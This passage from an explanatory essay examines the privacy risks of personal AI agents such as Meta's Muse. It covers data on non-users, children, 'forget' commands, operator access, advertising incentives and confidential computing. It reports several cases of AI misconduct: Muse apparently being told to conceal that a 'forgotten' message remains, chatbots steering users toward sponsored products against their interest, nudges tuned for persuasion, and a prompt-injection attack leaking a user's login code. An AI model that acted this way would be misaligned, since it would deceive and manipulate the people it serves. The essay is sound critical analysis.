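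Identifying people who write under a false name is harder, but Simon Lermen and colleagues reported in February 2026 that language models could match pseudonymous accounts to real people or to their other accounts. In their best setting, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they made were correct. The best older method found almost none. Leaving out surnames therefore offers little protection to the people in Ruth's mailbox, since a description such as "my friend from the clinic who moved back from Lisbon" may be enough to identify somebody.

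None of these experiments used a personal agent with a mailbox, a bank account and a calendar. Such an agent should profile people more accurately than GPT-4 did from Reddit comments, because today's models are far more capable and private letters often state outright what public comments only hint at. Its accuracy on illness or debt is harder to predict. A false conclusion is also harmful if the agent acts on it, for instance by emailing Ruth's mother about a pregnancy that doesn't exist.

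### People who never joined

Ruth's sister has no agent, but Ruth's agent may have a page about her that covers her divorce, new address and money worries. She shared these details in letters meant only for Ruth. In terms of contextual integrity, the transmission principle (the condition under which information is shared) was that Ruth would keep the letters to herself, but the agent has since made them part of a searchable file on a company's computers.

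Ruth's sister can't consent to this because nobody asks her. She may not know that Ruth has an agent, since an email to Ruth looks the same whether or not a program reads it. If she found out, she could stop writing, but the agent would already have her earlier messages. Krištopaitytė (2026) points out in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that people have no way to opt out.

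Krištopaitytė also warns that Meta's 3.9 billion users could feed Muse's memory with details about friends and family. This is an upper limit for now, as Meta reported about 10 million people who had used Muse by October. But even that number affects many others. The United States and Canada have about 380 million inhabitants, so roughly 2.6% of them had tried Muse. If somebody corresponds with 50 people and each has a 2.6% chance of being among those users, the chance that at least one is comes to

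1 − 0.974^50 ≈ 73%.

The real figure is probably lower, because users tend to know each other and some never connected a mailbox. Still, people who avoid Muse can't assume it has no information about them.

Meta faced this complaint in 2011, when an advocacy group made accusations against Facebook over "shadow profiles" of people who had never signed up. Scientific American's *Social Media Sites Can Profile Your Contacts* explains that companies could build such profiles from the phone address books that many apps ask to access. An agent's page on a person can contain the history of a friendship, while an address book entry typically contains only a name, a number and perhaps a birthday.

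Other people's messages can also reveal a lot about someone whose own messages the agent never sees. In 2019, James Bagrow, Xipei Liu and Lewis Mitchell estimated that the posts of a Twitter user's contacts alone could provide about 95% of the accuracy achievable in predicting what that user would write. Predicting words is very different from predicting a diagnosis, but the result suggests that sharing little offers limited protection to people whose friends share a lot.

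A reasonable objection is that people have always kept personal information about each other. A human assistant knows about the boss's difficult brother, and a diary may record a friend's affair. Nobody needs a sister's permission to remember her divorce, nor should they. An agent that had to ask every guest before noting an allergy would be of little use for planning a dinner.

This objection is convincing for the allergy and for most of the information an agent needs for its user's requests, but it is weaker for a standing file on everybody's disputes. A human assistant forgets most of what doesn't matter and normally works for one employer, while an agent's operator might hold pages about Ruth's sister in the virtual machines of Ruth, their mother and two old school friends. If Meta keeps those machines apart, Muse is much more like many separate human assistants than like one company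 with a file on the sister.

Offering non-users a real opt-out is hard because Muse would have to recognise Ruth's sister wherever she appears, so Meta would need to keep a list of people who don't want it to hold their data. Meta could store scrambled versions of their email addresses and let each virtual machine check its own mail against them. That would work for emails the sister sends from her usual address, but not when Ruth tells Muse in a chat, "my sister is getting divorced".

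A more practical remedy is to limit, by default, what agents record about other people. An agent could keep facts that a task has used, such as the allergy, and delete the rest after a few weeks. It would sometimes have to search the mailbox again, which takes a little longer. Ruth could still tell it to remember anything she considered important.

### Children

Children are in much the same position, except that a parent decides for them. Ruth's agent needs Sam's allergy information and his doctor's name to book the appointment. Parents have always handled such details, but an agent can build them into a record that starts before the child can read and includes illnesses, school reports and arguments at home. That record may cover ten years by the time Sam is old enough to object to it.

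Family life is central to the product Meta has in mind. Osmonbekov (August 2026) described an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg imagined an agent working "24/7 on your behalf" in every part of life. His examples ranged from sleep and training to baking with one's daughter.

Meta labels Muse as a product for adults, but TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* reports that experts and children's safety campaigners warn of severe risks to children and teenagers, both from Muse and from Muse Charm, a planned keychain companion. They object to the combination of a toy-like design and always-on microphones. An age limit on accounts doesn't keep information about children out of adults' emails, and a microphone in the kitchen would pick up a child's friends as well as the child.

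### What "forget" removes

Meta promises that users can always tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. TIME found that this doesn't necessarily erase the chat message in which a user shared the information. If Ruth tells Muse to forget her sister's divorce, for example, her original message about it may remain. Muse's instructions also appear to forbid it from pointing this out or presenting it as "something Muse failed to erase".

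Leaving the message in the chat is defensible, because people may want to keep a conversation while removing a conclusion that Muse drew from it. But telling the agent not to mention that the message remains is unjustified, because someone who asks an assistant to "forget" something will probably assume that the information is gone, and the agent could correct that in one sentence.

| Where the divorce is recorded | What "forget" does |
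|---|---|
| Muse's note about it | Removes it, according to Meta |
| Ruth's chat message to Muse | May leave it in place |
| The sister's letters in Ruth's mailbox | Leaves them, since they are not part of Muse's memory |
| Conclusions drawn from it, such as "may ask Ruth for a loan" | Not publicly known |
| A copy of the files that Ruth exported earlier | Leaves it |
| Notes in the mother's own Muse | Leaves them |

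Lessons that Muse has already passed to Meta without names are also unlikely to change.

Telling an agent to forget something does not always delete it. SurrealDB's *Forgetting memories*, a guide to memory software for agent developers, describes a "forget" command that by default retires a fact but keeps its history. Developers must request permanent removal separately, and even then SurrealDB keeps records of earlier decisions and answers for a time. Its log records each use of the command but omits the request, because an entry reading "forget my sister's divorce" would preserve the fact. Turning off a memory feature can also leave its contents in place. Mistral's *What is the Memories feature?*, a help page for its assistant Vibe, tells users to clear their memories before switching the feature off.

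A forgotten fact may also return if Ruth's mailbox stays connected, because an hourly update could create a new note from her sister's emails. Neither Meta's announcement nor TIME's analysis explains whether Muse prevents this. A rule such as "never record the divorce" would itself be a record of the divorce. The software could instead keep a list of emails that it must not summarise again, but that list would not cover new emails from her sister.

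Ruth can test this by exporting Muse's files and searching them for her sister's name, then doing both again a day later, after the hourly and nightly updates have run. Her sister has no access to the files and would have to ask Ruth to look.

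## What a platform can do with the combined record

The files that Ruth can export from Muse show her what the agent has written in its virtual machine, but not what has already gone from there to the rest of Meta's systems. Critics of personal agents worry about the operator at least as much as about thieves. They argue that a company running agents for millions of people could learn enough to influence what those people buy, what they pay and which of its rivals can reach them.

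### How data leaves the virtual machine

The largest flow of data is probably the text that the software routinely sends to Muse's language model, which runs outside Ruth's virtual machine. The software sends text at every turn of the loop, and it has to include whatever the model is supposed to read, although Sheasha describes the data that leaves the machine as limited. If Ruth asks for a summary of Sam's referral letter, the software sends the whole letter, and over a year it could send most of her new mail too.

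Muse also sends telemetry, which normally covers errors, response times and which tools an agent used. Meta seems to count purchases too, since it was able to give investors figures on its users' shopping in October. Those figures may have come from Stripe, which runs the wallet. OpenAI's software also has to handle the details of each order, because its wallet shows them to the user for approval (OpenAI, 2026).

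Meta can also, by default, train its models on the queries people send them, though users can turn this off, as Axios reported at Muse's launch. Models sometimes repeat parts of their training data. Meta wrote in *Privacy Matters* (2023), a notice about its earlier AI features, that it trains its models to "limit the possibility" of private information appearing in answers to other people, but it did not promise to prevent this entirely.

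Meta uses both software and people to review conversations with its AI, according to the same notice. In another notice, Meta says that trained reviewers check voice conversations on its Quest headsets when machines are likely to misinterpret them. Neither notice is about Muse, but Meta has let people take part in some of Muse's work.

In September 2026, shortly after Muse gained the ability to telephone businesses, Meta began testing a "human concierge". Contractors quietly handled some of the calls that users had asked Muse to make, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Meta Muse is People* (Siegler, 2026). Meta turned the test on for half of its employees and offered an opt-out group (*Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls*, TechSpot, 2026). One call ended with a racist remark. Employees warned that sensitive information could reach the contractors, and one worried about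 the publicity, telling colleagues in a post that the test could suggest "their AI is not good enough" (quoted in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, Koebler, 2026).

A contractor learns very little from booking a haircut, but to phone Sam's clinic and move an appointment, the contractor needs Sam's name, his date of birth and probably the reason for the visit. Siegler points out that companies have often used people to back up AI products, including Facebook's assistant M a decade ago, but Ruth would still assume that she was telling only a machine.

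### Lessons without names

Muse agents also send Meta what they have learned about serving users. "Muse agents across many VMs teach each other through shared lessons", according to the internal instructions that TIME analysed. Each agent is supposed to remove names and other identifying details before it shares a lesson, such as when nudges are most persuasive. A Meta spokesperson told TIME that the company uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and doesn't pass them directly from one virtual machine to another.

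The obvious risk is that an agent removes too little identifying detail. A lesson about "a parent whose son goes to the only infusion unit in a small town" contains no name, but many people there would know who it was. If the roughly 2.5 million people who use Muse every day each produced one lesson a day, and the agents cleaned 99.9% of them properly, about 2,500 lessons a day would still identify somebody. Meta hasn't published a real figure, and later checks may catch some of the mistakes.

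Even if all identifying details were removed, Meta could learn how to get people to act from millions of agents reporting which reminders worked. De-identification protects individuals from exposure, but it doesn't limit how a company can use what it learns about people in general. It is also unclear whether opting out of training stops these reports.

### What the three companies allow themselves

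The table compares the rules for Muse, for ChatGPT and dots on personal plans, and for Google's assistant Gemini, which can connect to Gmail and other Google services. OpenAI's advertising rules come from its US privacy policy of April 2026, which The Keyword and PPC Land describe. The Gemini entries reflect Google's privacy notice as of early 2026.

| | Meta: Muse | OpenAI: ChatGPT and dots | Google: Gemini |
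|---|---|---|---|
| Training by default | Yes | Yes, except for some connected sources | Yes, on a sample of chats, but not directly on the Gmail inbox |
| Advertising | Meta promises to keep Muse conversations and files away from its ad systems | Personalised ads on the Free and Go plans, which don't include dots | Google doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users if this changes |
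| Retention | Meta's launch announcement gives no period; users can delete data | Chats stay until the user deletes them, then normally for up to 30 days | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| Opt-out | A setting stops the use of interactions for training | A setting stops training, and temporary chats stay out of both training and memory | Turning off "Keep Activity" stops training on new chats, which Google then keeps for up to 72 hours |

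All three companies train on personal users' conversations unless the user objects. OpenAI makes an exception for some connected sources, and says this can keep particular tool responses that an agent receives out of training even when the general setting is on. But Ruth would have to look up each connector to find out whether the exception covers her bank or her mailbox.

An agent can also keep information past the retention period for chats, because notes in its memory can remain after the conversations they came from are deleted.

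Under its policy, OpenAI shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners. It turns marketing cookies on by default for free users but exempts Plus subscribers. OpenAI also receives data from advertisers about what people have bought, which it uses to measure whether ads work.

### Meta's advertising promise

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking trails, for example, might see ads for boots. Meta said it would exclude topics such as health, religion and politics, and at first it did not apply the change in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Elsewhere, users could avoid this only by not talking to Meta AI.

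Meta made the opposite promise for Muse, saying at the launch that it "doesn't share a person's conversations or the data in their VM" with its ad systems. Both assistants are available in WhatsApp, so whether Ruth's question about hiking can feed the ad systems depends on which assistant she sends it to, and she may well not know the difference.

Nobody has shown that Meta breaks this promise, but Wheatley notes that the company would be technically able to look inside the virtual machine. The Next Web calls the promise "a policy rather than a property of the system", because on the ordinary version of Muse only Meta's rules keep the company out.

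Meta's wording also leaves some room, because it mentions conversations and data in the virtual machine but not the de-identified lessons, which are supposed to contain no personal data. Meta can also get information about purchases from the many online shops that run its tracking software and report sales so that it can measure its ads. If Muse buys boots from such a shop in Ruth's name, the shop may report the sale just as it would if she had bought them herself. Meta's ad systems would then have a record of the purchase without taking anything from her virtual machine.

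The promise is also expensive to keep. Suppose 2.5 million people each place one $200 order a month through Muse, and shops pay Meta 3%. The orders would come to $6 billion a year and Meta's fees to $180 million. Meta earned almost $200 billion from advertising in 2025, so if data from Muse raised that by 1%, it would bring in nearly $2 billion, about 11 times as much as the fees. The 3% and the 1% are guesses, and Muse may grow a lot, but the gap explains why critics don't want to rely on Meta's own promise, which it can change.

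### The argument about concentration

Put in order, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. An agent sees across services that used to hold separate parts of a person's life.
2. Its operator can join that information with what it already has.
3. The agent's memory makes it costly for the user to leave.
4. The operator can then influence purchases, prices and attention, or hold back rivals.

The evidence is good at the top of the list and becomes thinner further down.

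#### Seeing across services

Companies have already built agents that do this. In the incident that Ma describes, Meta's assistant, Muse, reminded a Meta employee about a message from her sister on Signal, another company's app. *Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Muse's privacy disclosures list 31 types of data, the second-highest number among the AI apps that the security company Surfshark compared. Such disclosures list what an app may collect, so they don't show how much it collects from a typical user. The Plaid connections that Muse users made in its first weeks are better evidence, because those people did link their bank accounts.

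#### Joining it with older data

Muse has connectors for Facebook and Instagram, so data flows into it from Meta's other services. Critics worry mainly about the reverse, that data from Muse will enter the profile Meta uses for advertising. Meta rules this out, and there is no evidence that it happens. The critics are therefore making a prediction, based mostly on what Meta has done with other data.

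In July 2026, Meta released Muse Image, an image maker that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into AI-made pictures. Account holders were included unless they opted out, and Meta didn't notify them when somebody used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The feature reused photographs that people had posted for their followers. Meta withdrew it after a public backlash, according to Public Citizen's *Meta Must Put Consent Before AI Data Collection*.

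When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it couldn't reliably match the users of the two services automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp changed its terms to allow this matching. The Commission found that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that it was possible. In 2017 it fined the company €110 million for giving misleading information, but the fine didn't separate the data again.

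Meta also began using conversations with Meta AI for advertising about two years after people started talking to the chatbot. These cases don't prove that the same will happen to Muse's data, but they make it unwise to treat a promise made at launch as permanent.

#### The cost of leaving

An agent learns a lot from a person over three years of use, and a new agent would start without that knowledge. Critics expect this to keep people with an operator even when its terms get worse.

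The notes themselves shouldn't make it hard to leave Muse. Muse exports its files on request as ordinary text that another agent can read. Anthropic has also let people import memories from other chatbots into Claude since March 2026. If Ruth switched agents, her new one could know about Sam's allergy and Daniel's shifts within minutes.

The rest would take longer. Ruth would have to reconnect the mailbox and the bank and decide on every permission. The export presumably wouldn't include her passwords, because Muse can't see them, but she could easily reuse any logins she keeps in a separate password manager such as 1Password. She would also lose whatever Muse had learned from other users. All this might take her an evening or two, which is annoying but unlikely to stop her from leaving.

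Dots are harder to leave because users can't see their dot's individual memories. ChatGPT's "memory sources" feature shows some of the saved memories and past chats behind an answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Seeing some of these records is still much less useful than being able to take all of them when leaving.

No one has published figures on how often people switch, and the products are too new to test this well. At least one early Muse user had moved most of his apps elsewhere by October. Switching creates its own privacy problem, because the old operator keeps Ruth's record until she deletes it and the new one starts another.

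#### Purchases

An agent that shops for people decides which products they see, or buys one for them. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that this creates a conflict of interest. They imagine a travel-booking agent that books an expensive partner hotel and doesn't mention cheaper ones with better reviews. The user sees a confirmed booking and has no reason to suspect anything. Each user loses little, so hardly anyone would sue.

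Genasci Smith and colleagues use Amazon as their main real-world example. Its "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in April 2025, buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026, Amazon merged it into Alexa for Shopping, which also draws on people's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon earns more if people stay in its app, and it gets a record of what they buy from competitors. It doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others, or whether advertising affects the choice. The researchers describe this incentive and lack of information, but don't claim to have found the agent steering anyone.

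Experiments show that a chatbot can steer people's choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2026) had about 2,000 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People who used the search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, slightly more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, people chose one 61.2% of the time. Adding a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference, and most people didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them.

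Choosing a free book matters less than choosing a mortgage, and people may be more careful when they spend their own money. But the chatbot still had to persuade someone, while an agent with permission to buy on its own can make the purchase without persuading anyone.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Addison Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would go along with such a scheme. They told the models that the company running the chatbot had commercial partners, then simulated users asking for flights. Most models put the company's interest ahead of the user's in at least some situations. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored flight that cost almost twice as much. When a user had already picked an airline, GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative 94% of the time.

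So an operator could probably steer its users, and might have little difficulty getting a model to help. Neither experiment tested a product such as Muse, and no one has publicly shown that a commercially available personal agent favours paying partners. Meta has an incentive to steer users because it plans to charge businesses when Muse completes a sale. Outside researchers could look for steering by giving hundreds of test accounts the same shopping task and comparing the results for shops that do and don't pay Meta.

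#### Prices and attention

An agent's records may include the most that its user would pay. Ruth told hers to spend up to $900 on a cottage. If the owner would normally ask for $780 but learned of her limit, he could ask for $900, and she would never know that she had paid $120 more. An operator could sell such information or use it to set its own prices. An agent designed to serve only its user would bargain without revealing the limit. Meta advertises Muse as a negotiator that can lower bills, and some users report savings. It is still only a prediction that leaks from agents will raise prices.

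Muse already has some influence over people's attention, since it contacts them unprompted and has instructions to learn which nudges work on them. Nobody has reported Muse using a nudge to promote a partner's sale, and Axios notes that it has no ads.

#### Watching competitors

An operator can also learn about other companies. If a new budgeting app became popular with Muse users, Meta would see the app's growth through the connectors before the public heard of it.

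Facebook did something similar with Onavo, which it bought in 2013. Onavo's app promised to protect people's data by routing their internet traffic through its own servers, and Facebook used that traffic to measure how often people opened other companies' apps. In 2018, the British Parliament published internal Facebook documents that included charts of WhatsApp's use from before Facebook bought it. Facebook shut Onavo's app down in 2019, and an Australian court later ordered two Meta subsidiaries to pay A$20 million for misleading the app's users. Onavo mainly showed Facebook which apps people used, whereas an agent's connectors also show what people do in them. It isn't publicly known whether Meta uses Muse's telemetry in this way.

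### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Companies can also use their control over a website to keep out other companies' agents. The leading dispute over this is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there.

Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025. It accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and of continuing after Amazon told it to stop. Amazon said that Comet put customers' data at risk and gave them a worse shopping experience. Perplexity replied in a blog post, *Bullying Is Not Innovation*, that a customer's agent should have the same rights as the customer, and that Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its ads.

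In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon in a preliminary ruling. She found that Comet probably entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and that the customers' permission was not enough. Her order barred Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, but an appeals court put it on hold later that month. If the judge's reasoning prevails, any website with accounts can decide which agents its customers may use there.

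Both sides have reasonable arguments. The security worry is real, since Brave's researchers had already tricked Comet into handing over a user's email address and login code. A shop can't protect its customers from a hijacked agent that looks like a normal browser. That alone makes Amazon's request that agents identify themselves reasonable.

But security doesn't fully explain Amazon's position. Amazon earned more than $50 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product bypasses those ads. Amazon has also blocked Muse, whose design and weaknesses differ from Comet's. Yet it sent its own agent, "Buy for Me", to other retailers' shops. In January 2026, small retailers complained that the agent had listed their products without permission, and Amazon told them they could opt out. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had said in October 2025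 that he expected to work with outside agents over time, which suggests that business terms matter as well as safety.

Amazon could make its security argument more convincing by publishing a standard that any agent can meet, including rules on identification and resistance to prompt injection, and by applying it to Alexa for Shopping too. If Amazon then refused an agent, customers would learn something about that agent's safety.

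Some companies that turn agents away have no rival product to protect. The restaurant booking service Resy says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, Axios reports. Resy's obvious concern is that agents will book all the good tables.

Amazon's block leaves Ruth with less choice and strengthens Amazon, but it also gives her some privacy by keeping Muse from looking up her Amazon orders in its own browser. Opening every website to every agent would help competition but make the combined records more complete.

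### Replies to the critics

Google and Apple already hold much of this data, which is a reason to doubt claims that agents created the problem. A person with an Android phone and a Gmail account has given Google years of emails, searches and locations, so Gemini adds fewer new facts about them than Muse would add for Meta. But Meta and OpenAI mostly had no access to people's email and bank accounts before agents, and their copies are in addition to Google's. Agents also draw conclusions from raw records and can act on them, which a stored mailbox can't do.

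Google's history also partly supports the companies' side. In 2017, Google announced that it would stop scanning Gmail messages to personalise ads, and it hasn't publicly reversed that decision, which suggests that a large advertising company can operate under such a limit for years.

Competition should also help. The operators of Muse, dots, Gemini, Claude Duet and Grok Bot are competing for the same users, and one that abused its position could lose them. People can also avoid operators entirely by running a model on their own computers. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that anyone may download, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for personal assistants and other uses where privacy matters. The documents it reads never have to go online. But it needs about 24GB to 32GB of memory, and the columnist who wrote about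 it for The Irish Times (2026) had a laptop with less than that.

Competition works best on qualities that users can see. Ruth would notice if Muse became slow, but she can't tell that it passed over a better cottage. Rivals could compete on their agents' loyalty to users only if someone measured it and published the results.

Meta's defenders can also say that its promises are enforceable. If the company secretly fed Muse's data to its ad systems, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. A 2020 FTC order, which followed a $5 billion settlement, also requires Meta to document safeguards for new uses of data, keep records for review and obtain an independent assessment every two years, as the privacy group EPIC set out in a letter to the FTC.

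Enforcement works much better against secret breaches than against open changes of policy. In October 2025, 36 privacy and consumer advocates and researchers asked the FTC to stop Meta from using AI conversations for ads, according to CDD's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta’s Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data*. Meta went ahead two months later. John Davisson of EPIC complained at the time of the FTC's "sordid history of letting Meta off the hook". Davisson is a campaigner and $5 billion is a large penalty, so his phrase may overstate the FTC's leniency. But the episode shows that Meta could announce new terms for Muse and apply them to later conversations, and users who objected would have to leave.

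In EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, Calli Schroeder reports that many people suspect Muse is another way for Meta to gather as much personal data as possible. That suspicion is hard to test because it concerns motives. Meta could have built Muse without separate virtual machines or an advertising promise, so gathering data can't have been Meta's only aim. Schroeder makes a stronger point about the word "agent", which may lead people to think that the software has a duty to work in their best interest, as a lawyer or an estate agent would. At present it has no such duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to place one on operators.

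People gain a lot from the combined record, and Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that broad access makes agents more effective. That benefit justifies letting the agent use the record for Ruth's own tasks, but it doesn't require Meta to train on her letters by default or take a fee from the shops the agent recommends to her. Meta already sells Muse subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, so it could offer subscribers an agent and take no money from the shops the agent chooses.

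## Technical limits on what the operator can see

Meta's rules forbid its staff to enter Ruth's virtual machine, but the company could still get in. Meta can change the rules, and they don't stop a dishonest employee or a thief with an administrator's access. The data would be safer if Meta had no technical means of reading it. Some chatbots already work roughly this way, and Meta has promised a version of Muse that will.

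Ordinary encryption doesn't achieve this. It can protect Sam's referral letter on its way to Meta's computers and, once it is stored there, from anyone who steals the disk. But a language model can't summarise an encrypted letter, so the server has to decrypt it first, and whoever controls the server can then read it. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, an analysis of a private mode in Meta's chatbot, explains that end-to-end encryption protects a message only between two endpoints, and the computer running the model is one of them. On Signal, both endpoints are people's own phones. Cryptographers can compute on data that stays encrypted, but their methods have so far been much too slow for large language models.

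### Confidential computing step by step

Confidential computing lets a server work on decrypted text in a part of memory that the server's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. As RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains, the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. This should keep the data secret even if an attacker controls the server's operating system.

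Ruth also needs evidence that the server really has such memory, and that the software inside it doesn't just forward her letters to Meta. Attestation provides this evidence. It is a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running. If her agent worked this way, summarising Sam's letter would go roughly as follows:

1. The server starts a virtual machine in protected memory. The processor encrypts that memory with a key that never leaves the chip.
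2. The processor signs a report containing a checksum of the software, known as the measurement. The signature can be traced back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. Ruth's phone checks the signature and looks up the measurement in a public list of released versions. For its AI features in WhatsApp, Meta has the app check a ledger that a third party keeps, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025).
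4. If everything matches, the phone opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory, and sends the key to Ruth's files through it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The agent decrypts the letter and passes it to the language model, which runs on graphics chips with similar protection.
6. The agent returns the summary and deletes its working copy of the letter. It encrypts any notes it wants to keep with Ruth's key before saving them.

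Without the public list, Meta could show auditors a harmless version of the software and run a different one for Ruth. But a listed version can still have flaws or backdoors. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) warns that attestation alone can't rule these out, so somebody has to inspect the software too.

In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator manages the host machine, network and storage around the protected memory, but doesn't get the keys or the decrypted memory. It could still switch Ruth's agent off and see when the agent was busy and how much data it sent.

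### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is the best-known consumer system of this kind. It handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for the phone. The servers use Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system. Apple says the servers delete each request after answering it and that its staff cannot log in to view requests.

Apple records every production version of the software in a public log, as the security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) points out, and phones send data only to servers running a logged version. Apple has also published some of the code and a research environment in which outsiders can test the system.

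Another safeguard makes it hard to target one person. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address, so someone who had tampered with a server couldn't steer Ruth's requests to it. An attacker who controlled 10 of 10,000 servers would get about 0.1% of all requests and couldn't choose whose.

A personal agent can't copy this design completely. It has to keep notes for years and work while the phone is off, so it can't delete everything after each answer. Ruth's virtual machine also belongs to her alone, and an attacker inside the company could probably find out which server it was on.

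### Muse's planned Confidential VM

Meta is developing its Confidential VM with Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal. It plans to keep the user's key on the user's device, let selected security firms audit the source code, and publish the finished programs and a log of versions. These are the right measures. Axios reported in September that Meta was aiming for a release before the end of 2026, but the option was still unavailable on 6 October, according to TIME, and it doesn't appear to have launched by early December.

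The announcement covers the whole virtual machine, including the user's data and conversations. But Muse's language model runs outside that machine, and its browser can too, according to XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026).

If that model stayed on ordinary servers, Meta could still read whatever the agent sent to the model, and the Confidential VM would mainly protect stored files. To block its own access, as promised, Meta has to protect the model's servers as well. It evidently can, since its WhatsApp system already runs language models in protected memory. It would also have to decide what happens to telemetry and to the "lessons" that Muse agents send back.

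Holding the only key causes some problems for Ruth. According to XenoSpectrum, a user's files persist but the same virtual machine doesn't run continuously. A confidential machine would need the key each time it restarted. If her phone were off, the agent might pay the electricity bill late, unless another trusted device or a protected key service could supply the key. If she lost the phone and had no backup, she would lose the agent's memory. Any recovery service that Meta controlled would give Meta a way to access that memory.

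Muse also writes its own tools, which complicates attestation. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes code integrity as a guarantee that no unauthorised party can add or change code in the protected environment, but an agent adds code routinely. The measurement could cover the Sentinel and the rest of the basic system, but not a program that Muse later writes to sort Ruth's receipts.

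### Attacks on confidential computing

The most relevant evidence comes from Meta's own WhatsApp system, which summarises messages in protected memory on AMD and Nvidia chips. The security company Trail of Bits audited it before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Four of the problems show what an attacker would have needed:

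| Problem | What the attacker needed | What the attacker could do | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system loaded some settings after taking the measurement | A job at Meta with the right access | Load malicious code that recorded every message | Reject dangerous settings |
| The measurement left out tables describing the hardware | Control of the software that runs the virtual machines | Add a fake device that read the protected memory | Check the tables' signatures at startup |
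| The check relied on the version number that AMD's firmware reported | A server with old, vulnerable firmware | Pass it off as an updated one and steal data | Check the number against AMD's signed certificate |
| Attestation reports had no time stamp or one-time value | One successful break-in | Reuse a stolen report on a fake server indefinitely | Tie each report to a single connection |

In the first two cases, the phone would have received a valid attestation while the attacker read the messages, so Ruth would have had no warning.

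Meta fixed all four before launch. Of the 28 problems, it fully resolved 16, partly resolved four and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed. NCC Group (2025), another security company, spent 115 person-days on a separate review. This is a good record, because Meta paid outsiders to examine the system and let them publish what they found. But that system only processes messages and returns an answer. Muse has a browser, long-term storage and many connectors, which leaves far more room for mistakes.

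Other researchers have attacked the hardware itself. In 2025, a team including researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham presented Battering RAM, a $50 circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. It secretly redirects memory accesses, and it defeated Intel and AMD protections on servers with DDR4 memory. The same year, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue presented TEE.fail, which reads the traffic to newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing under $1,000. They extracted the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations, which an attacker can use to make an unprotected computer look protected.

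These attacks need physical access to a server, and TEE.fail also needs control of its operating system. Meta has both, unlike an ordinary criminal, so the protection is weakest against the company it is supposed to keep out. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove which data centre a confidential virtual machine runs in. That would expose a fake server running somewhere else, but it wouldn't help much if the data centre's owner were the attacker. Meta now publishes the identities of authorised servers in external logs, which similarly makes a stolen key harder to use elsewhere.

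Confidential computing still protects users much better than a rule against accessing their data. On the ordinary version of Muse, one employee with the right access might be able to copy a user's files in minutes. To read data on protected machines on a large scale, Meta would have to tamper with hardware in its own data centres or release software that doesn't do what it claims, and enough people would probably know about it for somebody to disclose it.

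ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says the technology can't secure a whole system on its own and advises users to adopt it only when the expected benefit exceeds the development costs. The benefit is easy to see for an operator that holds 14 years of a family's mail.

### Agents and models at home

Ruth could avoid the operator by running both the agent and its language model at home. Meta's Muse Glimmer makes this more realistic than it was a year or two ago. Its 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) take up 60GB at the usual two bytes each, and Hugging Face lists a data-centre chip with 80GB as the practical minimum for this version. Compressing each parameter to about half a byte reduces the total to roughly 15GB. The model then fits on a well-equipped home computer with some room for the text being processed, though compression can make it a little less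 accurate.

Such a computer usually costs more than $1,000, the price of over four years of a $20-a-month subscription. If it drew 60 watts around the clock, it would use about 526 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $90 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner could also use it for other things.

Meta's Muse Glimmer is capable enough for many household jobs, but not reliable enough to use a bank account unsupervised. It scored 65.9% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer through its screen, and 23.5% on a test of banking tasks. Two open models of similar size scored lower on the banking test, so the weakness isn't unique to Muse Glimmer.

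The results on safety are more worrying:

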